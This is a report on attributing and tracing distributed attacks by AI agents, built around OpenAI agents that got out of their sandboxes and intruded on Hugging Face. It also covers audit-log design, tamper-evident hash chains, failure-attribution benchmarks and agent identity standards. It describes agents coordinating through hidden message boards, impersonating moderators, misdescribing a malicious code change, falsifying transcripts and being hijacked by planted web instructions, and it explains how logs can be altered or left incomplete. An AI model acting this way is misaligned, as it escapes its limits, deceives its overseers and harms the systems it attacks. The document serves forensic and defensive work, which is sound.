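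They also consider the evidence of agent activity good from March 6 but weaker for November 2025, when the requests were simpler. They say the records are consistent with agents learning these habits over several training runs but do not prove it. The Australian link gained support on the day the research appeared, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

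How much a shared trait should count depends on how often unrelated groups would show it too. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the trait if the operator is the same / chance if it is different).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of two sets of agents sharing an operator are 1 to 100 before anyone looks at the evidence. Both sets seek the same obscure statistics, which would happen half the time with one operator but only once in 200 times with two. That multiplies the odds by 100 and makes them even. Both sets also run on Azure. If that is nearly certain with one operator and has a one-in-four chance with two, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. A similar style of name, if it were five times as likely with one operator, would raise the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent.

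But the style of name may come from the model. In that case, agents that other customers run on the same model would choose similar names, and the style would not help identify the operator. The probability would stay at 80 percent, although the names would still be evidence of who developed the model. Targets and tactics may not be independent either, because both can follow from the task. If two companies tested their agents on the same public questions, the agents might visit the same sites and try the same tricks. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the use of such boards doesn't identify OpenAI.

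Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* attributes another set of messages to the wiki agents because most have matching destinations and similarly formatted labels, often a word followed by a number. No label appears in both sets, which Zenity Labs says is to be expected because the agents usually made up a label for each message. That is reasonable, but it means the labels themselves can't support the link. About a third of the messages concern targets that the original report on the wiki didn't mention, so for those the evidence is mainly technique and format.

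Volunteers have found more sites in the same way. Within hours of the first news report about the wiki, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group he belongs to has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. This kind of search takes little effort, but it mostly finds agents that resemble the ones already known.

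### Labels and timing

OpenAI's agents were unusually easy to study because the public services they used kept records. Their sandboxes restricted what they could reach, so they had to improvise by storing files and exchanging messages on those services. In *The Great Escape*, a study for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) suggests that three of their habits might also appear in deliberate attacks: storing results where later runs can find them, acting in bursts with pauses while the model reasons, and using labels that show how the agents have divided the work.

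Labels are probably the most useful for linking records. If part 7 of a job appears in one record and part 8 in another, an investigator has a reason to compare them even if they come from different accounts. Timing is better for recognising that an agent is at work, since a person typing or a simple script is unlikely to produce the same rhythm. It is much less useful for identifying whose agent it is, because any model that reasons between actions will pause.

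Fetterman expects criminals to leave fewer of these traces, because software built for attacks uses private infrastructure instead of public websites. He also calls the OpenAI activity "fully traceable through public records", which seems too strong. Cable and colleagues warn that the public records they used are incomplete and that private scans could have concealed successful attacks. METR's count of 700 attackers came from OpenAI's internal records, and nobody could have obtained it from public ones.

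### Whether distribution makes attribution impossible

Schroeder de Witt calls attribution very difficult. Calling it impossible would mean assuming that the parts of an operation share no habits or infrastructure, that no company has a record of the source, and that the source will never come forward. All three assumptions were false in July, but a careful attacker could make some of them true.

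An attacker would find it hardest to keep the agents from sharing anything. Agents that build on one another's work need somewhere to leave it, and OpenAI's agents used a message board and a storage account. An attacker who keeps the agents apart still needs an orchestrator to collect their results. The attacker can encrypt the files and use a new storage account for each victim, but the work from a single operation has to be brought together somewhere. Someone who finds that place can link the parts of the operation, though it may be on a machine that no investigator can reach.

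Whether a company has a record of the source depends on where the model runs. OpenAI had transcripts of its own agents, and Anthropic used its account records in the espionage and distillation cases. When a downloadable model runs on private hardware, no model provider has such records. Investigators then have to rely on the kinds of evidence used in older cases, such as server rentals, payments and operator mistakes. Open control panels exposed the campaign against online shops, and would have done so whichever model the attackers had used.

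OpenAI came forward as the source in July because it had not meant to attack anyone and was investigating an internal alarm, whereas a criminal would have kept quiet. It also confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so outsiders who used the wiki as a reference knew whose agents they were comparing against. These cases don't show how well shared targets, labels and timing would identify an operator who never confirmed anything.

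An attacker can also plant a false flag, meaning evidence that points to someone else. No attempt to do this is known in the OpenAI incidents, but the agents did some of the things it would require. They acted through real users' accounts and discussed on the wiki how to impersonate its moderators. According to METR, one agent also described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless.

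Now that the wiki data is public, anyone could fake the same traces by telling their agents to choose names in the same style, repeat the same phrases and visit the same sites. Copying can't explain the matches that Cable and colleagues found for April to June, because the wiki data came out only in September. It could in principle explain some of the later activity they report, which continued until September 16. Shared software such as the free program Cairn is also weak evidence, because anyone can use it.

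Unpublished details are much harder to fake. To frame OpenAI for the July attack, someone would have had to use the same storage account and credentials that matched those in OpenAI's preserved files before either company had told anyone what it had found. Investigators who want to test a suspect's story or a confession therefore have good reason to leave some details out of their public reports.

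The model used in an attack may be the most misleading clue to who was behind it. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, because the hosted models it tried first refused to process the attacker's commands. Any traces of GLM-5.2 on its machines would therefore have come from the defenders. Schneier thinks that if the July agents had been a Chinese company's model, the result would have been "an international crisis". If the weights had been public, the model's origin would have revealed almost nothing about who was running it, but governments might have reacted to the developer's nationality before anyone had identified the operator.

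## Audit logs that allow the pieces to be rejoined

OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their evidence in July only because both had records of what the agents had done. An audit log is an organisation's record of actions, kept so that others can later check who did what. When the parts of an attack get past every monitor, investigators have to reconstruct the attack from these logs.

An audit log has a short entry for each action and covers many agent runs, while a transcript records a single run in full and can be millions of tokens long. Developers also keep debugging traces, which show how long each step took and where a program failed, but they often keep only a sample, and a trace may omit who authorised the work. A monitor's alarm is only a judgement about one of these records and can't stand in for the record itself. If a provider keeps only the transcripts that set off alarms, an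 investigator who later learns of a split attack will find that most of its parts are gone.

An agent's settings cannot replace a log of its actions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to one outside lawyer. The agent's settings let it email any address, so only a log can show whom it emailed.

### What each entry needs

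To join scattered actions later, an investigator needs roughly eight details about each one.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time to the second, in one time zone | Puts entries from different logs in order |
| Agent run | An identifier for one run of one agent | Separates agents that share an account or machine |
| Credential | A short code computed from the credential, not the credential itself | Finds other actions with the same credential |
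| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acts for | Leads to whoever authorised the work |
| Parent task | The larger task, and the run that assigned this part | Leads from a worker to its orchestrator |
| Tool | The program or service that the agent called | Shows what kind of action it was |
| Target | The system, file or recipient | Finds other actions against the same target |
| Result | Success, refusal or error, and how much data came back | Separates damage from failed attempts |

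In the July intrusion, according to OpenAI, many of its agents used the same credential for the package server, so the credential could not be used to tell them apart. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs when it rebuilt the server. The transcripts METR received had start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the missing times, then checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

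The result field matters because, according to Fortune (2026), most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed. An employee who worked on the company's analysis also said that every destructive command to its cloud services was in a test mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. Anyone reading a log of requests without their results would have thought the attack far more damaging than it was, and would have missed most of it if the log had recorded only successful changes.

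Designers of audit logs sometimes leave out the target of an agent's action. Zhao examined a draft standard for agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient.

### Five of the sixteen steps

Suppose a provider logs every tool call, and five steps of the customer-list theft appear among thousands of other entries.

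| Time | Run | Credential | Tool | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | r-31 | c-08 | Web search | Company's public site | Three system names |
| 10:02 | r-77 | c-15 | Login | Staff portal | Accepted |
| 10:40 | r-52 | c-22 | Database query | Customer table | 48,000 rows |
| 11:05 | r-90 | c-31 | File copy | Archive folder | One file |
| 11:31 | r-64 | c-40 | Upload | Outside storage | Sent |

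No two entries share a run, credential, tool or target. An investigator who starts from the upload knows that a file left the company, but has to guess which earlier copy produced it and which query produced the copy. If ten copies and twenty queries from that morning are plausible, these two links alone have 200 possible combinations.

Now suppose the provider's software gives every job a task identifier and passes it on whenever one agent starts another.

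| Run | Action | Task | Parent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-31 | Web search | T-7 | r-01 |
| r-77 | Login | T-7 | r-01 |
| r-52 | Database query | T-7 | r-01 |
| r-90 | File copy | T-7 | r-52 |
| r-64 | Upload | T-7 | r-52 |

One search for T-7 returns all sixteen steps. The parent field links the upload to r-52, which started it, and then to r-01, the orchestrator. The entry for r-01 includes the principal.

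This works if the provider or company runs the software that starts the workers, so it would help with a company's own agents, including a team that an attacker has hijacked. If an attacker runs the orchestrator on private hardware and opens sixteen accounts, the log will show sixteen separate tasks without parents. A blank parent field would be suspicious only if honest agents always had to fill it in, which depends on how they get their credentials.

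A parent field can also fail to show which agents were directing others. In July, OpenAI's test software started each agent separately, so the field would have contained the same test for nearly every run, even though the agents were assigning work to one another through the message board. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that led back to one coordinating agent. An investigator needs to know what each agent read, as well as what started it, to reconstruct these chains of assignments.

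### Joining records by cause

A provenance graph links records by cause. Each action is a point, and an arrow runs from one action to another if the second used something the first produced. In the theft, arrows run from the login to the query, then to the copy, then to the upload. An investigator can find these steps by following the arrows backwards from the upload, and can ignore the thousands of actions that didn't contribute to it.

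In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built and tested EMFA, a system that works this way. It is designed to explain accidents. Given the log of a team of agents that failed at a task, it looks for the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the task succeed.

1. EMFA finds the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
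2. A language model turns the log into a graph, with an arrow from each step that produced some information to the steps that used it.
3. The program follows the arrows backwards from the failure, and the model marks where an error entered, spread or was put right.
4. The model also looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress.
5. This leaves at most four suspect steps. The model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure, and picks one.

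The researchers tested EMFA on Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs in which human experts had agreed on the responsible agent and step. Of these logs, 58 come from a hand-designed team and 126 from teams assembled by software. *Step accuracy* is the share of logs in which a method names the exact step, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it names the right agent. Agent accuracy is more lenient because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. CHIEF, in the table below, is an earlier method that also builds a graph.

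| Method | Agent, designed team | Step, designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Giving a model the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

A model that reads the whole log is hardly better than chance at finding the step, and on the assembled teams it is slightly worse than chance. The graph helps a good deal, since step accuracy fell from 32.8 to 19.0 percent on the designed team and from 50.0 to 29.4 percent on the assembled teams when the researchers let the model choose suspects directly from the log. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is less certain, because on the designed team it amounts to two logs out of 58.

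These results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Three newer downloadable models did worse in the same system, but the researchers did not test the strongest current models, which might do better. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) reports finding the faulty step more accurately than methods that rely on a language model, in 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a separate benchmark, also gives credit for answers within a few steps of the right one.

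At these accuracies, the tools can suggest where an investigator should look first, but their output would be poor evidence against a particular agent. Attributing an attack would probably be harder still. Who&When provides a complete log with every step under the right agent's name, whereas the victim of a distributed attack has fragments under many names. There may also be no mistake to find, because each worker did its job correctly and the harm was intended.

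### Making entries hard to alter

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the entries that connect the parts. Engineers guard against this with hash chains. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry number i is

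hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ),

where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of the entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't fit.

If an intruder changes "48,000 rows" in the third sample entry to "0 rows", the stored hash no longer matches the entry. If the intruder corrects that hash, the fourth entry no longer fits the third, so the intruder has to recompute every later hash too. An intruder with full control of the log can do that, and the new chain will pass every internal check. Cutting off the last two entries is even easier, because the first three still form a valid chain. Someone else therefore has to keep a copy of a recent hash for comparison.

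Entries in append-only storage can't be changed or deleted for a set period, so an intruder can't rewrite the chain without controlling the storage itself. But if the company under investigation runs the storage, outsiders still have to trust that company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

Signed checkpoints reduce that dependence. At regular intervals, the company signs the latest hash and sends it to another party, such as a service that certifies when it received a document. If someone later changes an entry made before the checkpoint, the recomputed hash will no longer match the signed one. Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be changed without detection. With hourly checkpoints, an intruder who took over the log at 10:50 could still rewrite the login at 10:02 and the query at 10:40.

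A signature proves that someone with a particular key signed an entry, but not that the entry is true or who first obtained the key. After one agent in the July intrusion accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages, and METR counted at least 19 agents with keys and 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. The signatures could show that several messages came from the same agent, but nobody had vouched for that agent. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

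None of these methods helps if the first version of an entry is false, so the most important precaution is to have something other than the agent write the log. For example, a gateway that handles all of a company's outgoing email can record each message, regardless of what the agent writes about it. Zhao cites *Hearsay*, an experiment by Dai and colleagues that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

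### Actions that nobody recorded

Even if a log is perfectly protected, no one can tell from the log alone whether it is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails *a* and *b* with approval and *c* without, and leaves *c* out of its log. In the other, it sends only *a* and *b*, both with approval. The log and its hashes, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both histories, so someone who reads only the log cannot tell them apart and cannot conclude that the agent sent nothing without approval.

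*Mandato* (2026) says that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator, but that can be true only of entries that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is more careful and states that its system does not try to guarantee completeness.

A second record kept outside the agent's log can expose a gap in it, though it may not explain the gap. In another version of Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each message, the firm could probably tell which of these happened.

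Missing records can also lead an auditor to report a violation that didn't happen. If the approval server lost an hour of its log, an approval that seems to be missing may have been in the lost part. Zhao would call such a case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing. One reliable outside record and a complete list of approvals are enough to prove that an agent broke a rule, but to prove that it never did, the company needs an outside record that no action could have bypassed.

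### How good the July records were

While Hugging Face was shutting the intruder out, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from their relay on Modal. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier, its staff matched these logs with records from its own servers and sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. The true number of actions may be higher because the company did not recover all of the relay's logs.

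Agents running on GLM-5.2 did most of the log reading and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The logs contained stolen credentials, and running the model on the company's own machines also kept those in-house.

The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. Several of its security systems had also detected parts of the attack while it was going on, but nobody had connected the alerts or treated them as urgent enough.

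Hugging Face also concluded from records of network traffic that nobody had copied its internal database in bulk. Outside records like these are good evidence on that point, because large transfers are hard to hide from a system that measures all traffic, but they would be much weaker evidence against a small leak. noze adds that no independent forensic team had confirmed the company's account.

OpenAI's records were fuller but also had gaps. To measure the gaps, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked in its transcripts for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of relevant board activity. But most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because some sandboxes had been reset, so METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90 percent of the activity. OpenAI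 copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the machines it ran on. METR considers it unlikely that the agents had altered much of the board, but could not rule it out.

METR also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These statements can both be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI counted different attempts. METR saw only obvious tests and warns that more careful falsification would be harder to spot.

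The AI analysts also made errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The records are good enough to establish the main course of the attack, on which several sources agree, but an unusual claim about a single agent is worth checking against the original transcript.

### Legal duties and gaps in coverage

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Zhao explains that, after an amendment in July 2026, this duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The duty therefore did not apply during any of the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

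The article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question, or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of these details, but in September 2026 one relevant international standard was still a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

The duty will not cover many agents, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. A general coding agent may not qualify, and a criminal who runs a downloadable model would ignore the rule. The Act's separate duty to report incidents may also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July breach.

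A company that keeps extensive logs can also miss half of an attack. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, matched each stage of the July attack to the logs that would show it. Logs from individual machines show the commands an intruder runs there. Once the intruder uses stolen credentials elsewhere, the evidence is in the audit logs of the cloud service and of the system that manages the company's servers. Commands in either place can appear under a legitimate service account, because the intruder is acting through a program that belongs there.

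### How long to keep logs, and at what price

Retention matters because organisations often recognise an attack late. The earliest event in OpenAI's table is from April 20, three months before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept records for only 30 days, by July 20 it would have lost everything from before June 20, including the origins of the message board in May. The records also survived because staff preserved the compromised package server's storage when they took the server offline in early July, although its replacement started empty.

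Storing audit entries is fairly cheap. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day with 50 actions each, and logs each action in a one-kilobyte entry. The entries would take up 50 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year of entries would cost around $365 a month. Full transcripts take up much more space, and analysing them can cost far more than storing them. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days.

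Privacy is a reason to limit what a log contains, because the fields that let an investigator reconnect an attack also show what each customer was working on, when and with whom. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the details of each entry and allows the owner to reveal them one entry at a time. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted details after a set period but keeps the rest of the entry. The log's hash chain still passes its checks because the hashes don't depend on the encrypted text. After that, an investigator can see that an agent took an action and whether the system allowed it, but the erased details may include the recipient or file that would have linked that action to the next step.

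*Mandato* replaces some sensitive details with their hashes. If someone later produces the original, an auditor can confirm that it matches. A plain hash gives little protection to anything easy to guess, because anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and compare the results. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. But two companies can then recognise the same address or credential in each other's logs only if they use the same secret. A match of that kind first connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

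## Identity design for agents

Investigators can use an audit log to trace an attack to its source only if the names in the log belong to whoever acted. In the July intrusion, most of the account names in Hugging Face's records belonged to people who had nothing to do with it. Engineers are now designing identity systems that would show which agent acted and on whose behalf. These systems could make a company's own agents much easier to trace, but they offer less protection against an attacker who can choose which names to use, or use none.

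### Names, proofs and permissions

An identifier is a name. A credential proves that whoever presents it is entitled to that name. An authorisation sets out what the holder may do, and a delegation chain records who passed that authority to whom.

SPIFFE, an open specification for identifying software inside company networks, separates a program's name from the proof that the name belongs to it. The name consists of the organisation that issued it and the program's job, such as handling payments in the billing department. Because anyone can copy the name, the program also presents a signed document, which other programs check against the issuer's public keys. The document doesn't grant any permissions, so a database that recognises the payments program still has to check whether it is allowed to read the customer table.

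Many companies give their agents an API key, a long password for software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards institute, warns that a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. The key also usually gives broad access, and agents that share a key look alike in the logs.

### Four names for one agent

An agent needs separate names for its model, its configuration, the single run and the principal, because each leads an investigator to something different.

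| Name | What it identifies | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, which many agents share | Finding other agents that may have the same fault |
| Deployed agent | One set of instructions, tools and permissions | Finding bad instructions or excessive access |
| Run | One execution, with its own context | Finding the transcript and stopping that run |
| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acts for | Finding out who authorised the work |

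The name of an agent's model does little to identify the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) considers two agents built from the same release. A hash of the model's weights is the same for both, so it can group agents by model but can't distinguish between these two. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that most weaknesses are in the deployed agent, because someone can plant instructions, steal a credential or misuse a tool without changing the model.

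*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for identifying single runs. It gives an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the session. It can come with further information, such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to the instances that created this one or that this one created. A saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from both answers, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor.

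A provider can assign these links only when it can see one instance create another. Chan and colleagues point out that users could combine the outputs of two hosted instances in a system of their own without the provider detecting it. An orchestrator on private hardware is one such system. Users can also break a link by manually copying text from one session into another.

### Short-lived credentials with lasting names

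A credential that expires within minutes can still be traced if its replacements carry the same name. Under SPIFFE, programs automatically receive new keys and certificates before the old ones expire, but their names stay the same, so an investigator can search months of logs for one name.

However, a SPIFFE name may cover several running copies of a program doing the same task. Sixteen workers with the same configuration could all share one name, and the log would then not show which of them acted, as with a shared account. A company that wants to trace individual runs has to put a run identifier in the name or record it elsewhere.

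OAuth 2.0 is a protocol that lets a user authorise one service to use another on their behalf, such as a calendar that reads flight bookings from an airline. It uses digital passes called tokens, which are unrelated to the word fragments by which AI providers charge. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service it has to call. An authorisation server checks the old token and issues the new one, which can have narrower permissions and last as little as a minute.

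The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation. If a worker impersonates an employee, its token names only the employee, and the service it calls can't tell the two apart. If the employee delegates to the worker, the token names both. It has an "actor" field for the worker, and that field can contain another for whoever called the worker, and so on back to the start:

employee 204 → (worker r-52 → (orchestrator r-01))

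The outermost actor is the current one, here the worker, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. When a service decides whether to allow a request, it must ignore the earlier actors, which the standard treats as "informational only". The nested names help an investigator afterwards, but a service that follows the standard can't refuse a worker's request on the grounds that an untrusted orchestrator started the worker.

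The server may also omit the record of delegation, and a single omission breaks the chain for every later step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain over several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see.

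Websites have a different problem, because they have usually never dealt with an agent's operator. A site can read the name a visiting program gives itself, but any program can give any name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests.

1. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address.
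3. The site fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.

The address serves as the agent's name, so the provider can replace its keys as often as it likes and sites will still recognise the agent. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. In the simplest version, a signature covers only the name of the site, so anyone who copies the signature can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page and the type of request.

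A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't identify the run or the principal unless the provider adds that information.

### Sixteen workers with ten-minute credentials

Suppose a company's own agents carry out the sixteen-step theft. Employee 204 asks an orchestrator for a report on competitors. One web page the orchestrator reads contains planted instructions that hijack it, and it starts sixteen workers that steal the customer list. Each worker runs for an hour and renews its credential every ten minutes, so together they use 96 credentials.

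A month later, the list turns up for sale. The credentials have expired and the sandboxes are gone, but the customer database still has a log entry for a query at 10:40 that returned 48,000 rows. How the company identified its agents determines what the investigator can learn from that entry.

| Question | Shared service account | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|
| What name is in the entry? | "Reporting service" | Run r-52, for employee 204 |
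| Which run made the query? | Any of the 100 that were using the account at 10:40 | r-52 |
| What started that run? | Unknown | Orchestrator r-01 |
| What else did the operation do? | Possibly anything logged under the account that day | Every action whose chain includes r-01 |
| Whose authority did it use? | The reporting department's, at best | Employee 204's |
| Was that person at fault? | Unknown | Unknown without r-01's transcript |

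With the shared account, the investigator learns little more than that the query came from inside the company or from an outsider with a stolen credential. If the server that issued the credentials recorded which machine received each one, and the database recorded which credential it accepted for the query, the investigator could trace the query to a machine, though that would not connect the query to the other fifteen workers.

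The delegation chain lets an investigator find all sixteen workers with one search for r-01, even though they used 96 different credentials. But the chain ends at employee 204, who only wanted a report and would be wrongly punished if a manager took the chain as proof of guilt. The chain records whose authority the workers used, so the investigator still has to read r-01's transcript to find the planted instructions.

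Something other than the agent has to write the chain, as with an audit log, or a hijacked orchestrator could name another run in place of its own. The authorisation server therefore has to check which program is asking for each token. The token exchange standard makes this check optional, but Jones, Nadalin and colleagues warn that without it, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

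Narrower permissions could have prevented the theft. Otsuka and colleagues say that each step in a chain should narrow what the next agent may do. If employee 204's request had given the orchestrator access only to public websites and one folder for the report, none of its workers could have read the customer table. Narrowing wouldn't help if the task needed both the customer table and outside email, because two workers could combine their permissions, as in the earlier salary records example.

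A chain also makes it easier to stop an attack in progress. Closing the shared account stops all 100 agents that use it, whereas with a chain the company can try to stop just the ones that r-01 started. But cancelling the orchestrator's token does not cancel the tokens that came from it unless the company has built that in. Otherwise, the workers can carry on until their own credentials expire, in this case for up to ten minutes.

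### Standards, drafts and proposals in late 2026

Some pieces of this example are established standards. Token exchange has been a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) since 2020, which means it has passed public review and the IETF's steering group has approved it. SPIFFE is a published specification that companies already use, and Otsuka and colleagues rate it production-ready for proving which program is making a request.

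The rest is less settled. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months. A working group can adopt a draft as the basis for a standard, as one did in September 2026 with the proposal for signed web requests.

| Work | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Optional record of delegation | Adopted standard |
| SPIFFE | Lasting names with short-lived proofs | Published specification, in use |
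| Signed web requests, by Meunier and Major | Names that websites can check | Working-group draft |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Common rules for checking a chain | Individual draft |
| IDs for instances, by Chan and colleagues | Names for single runs, with links between them | Research proposal |

A second individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), is meant to make different kinds of token describe delegation in the same way. That version expired on November 1, 2026. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) may sound like an official standard because it has a version number and describes a "standard extension", but it is one author's proposal.

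*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a user could delegate to an agent using three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. A website could then check that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents, and whether that person allowed the action.

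Users would prefer to give permissions in ordinary language, but phrases like "sensitive data" are too vague for software to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into exact rules about files and databases, which the user then approves. This approach depends on users reading the rules, and NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without looking.

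The institute's own project is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlined a possible demonstration of how existing standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference session. In November, the NCCoE was still asking for comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to help decide the project's scope ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI). A white paper by the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains a widely used login standard, lists the tools already available and sets an agenda for the missing ones.

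NIST argues that companies should build on existing identity standards, and that most of the trouble comes from old bad habits such as sharing passwords. But Otsuka and colleagues think that systems designed for people can't be adapted to agents, because anyone with the weights can copy an agent, and it may behave differently on the same input. NIST seems to be right about a company that wants to trace its own agents, since the worked example needs only existing standards and careful record-keeping. Otsuka and colleagues have the stronger case when a chain passes between organisations, because no adopted standard lets the second organisation check all the earlier steps.

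In November 2025, a key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. A year later, there is still little evidence from large deployments.

### How organisations identify agents now

Most organisations still work much like the left-hand column of the worked example. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues collected, only 21.9 percent treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. Others let agents use an employee's credentials, so the agent's actions appear in the logs as that employee's.

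Another analysis in their report covered 27 million software identities in companies and found 144 for each human one. That figure includes every kind of program, so it doesn't show how common agents are, but it suggests how many identities an investigator may have to search. Surveys like these often come from companies that sell identity products, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

On public websites, the name a visitor gives does not reliably show whether it is an AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Cequence. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that used the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error, because the software was trying stolen passwords in bulk. These fake visits were about one and a half times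 as numerous as the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

At a telephone company, a genuine agent posed as an ordinary desktop browser. Its traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks. It signed in for customers, read their bills and put devices in their shopping carts. A browser update exposed it, because the company's human customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version, while nearly all of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as if a single operator had updated every machine at once. The company let the agent continue under monitoring because it appeared harmless.

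### Whether IDs help against attackers

As a defence against distributed attacks, the case for agent IDs depends on three premises.

1. Agents that can do serious harm will carry IDs.
2. A valid ID comes from the agent that it names.
3. The ID leads to a person or organisation that can answer for the agent.
4. Therefore investigators can trace a harmful action to someone responsible.

Attackers have no reason to give their agents IDs. Chan and colleagues discuss a case much like a distributed attack, in which a user's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But the user could choose providers that don't issue IDs or run the agents privately. The telephone company could then refuse to connect any agent without an ID.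 Even then, Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs would mainly save the police time, since they could also trace the calls through internet addresses.

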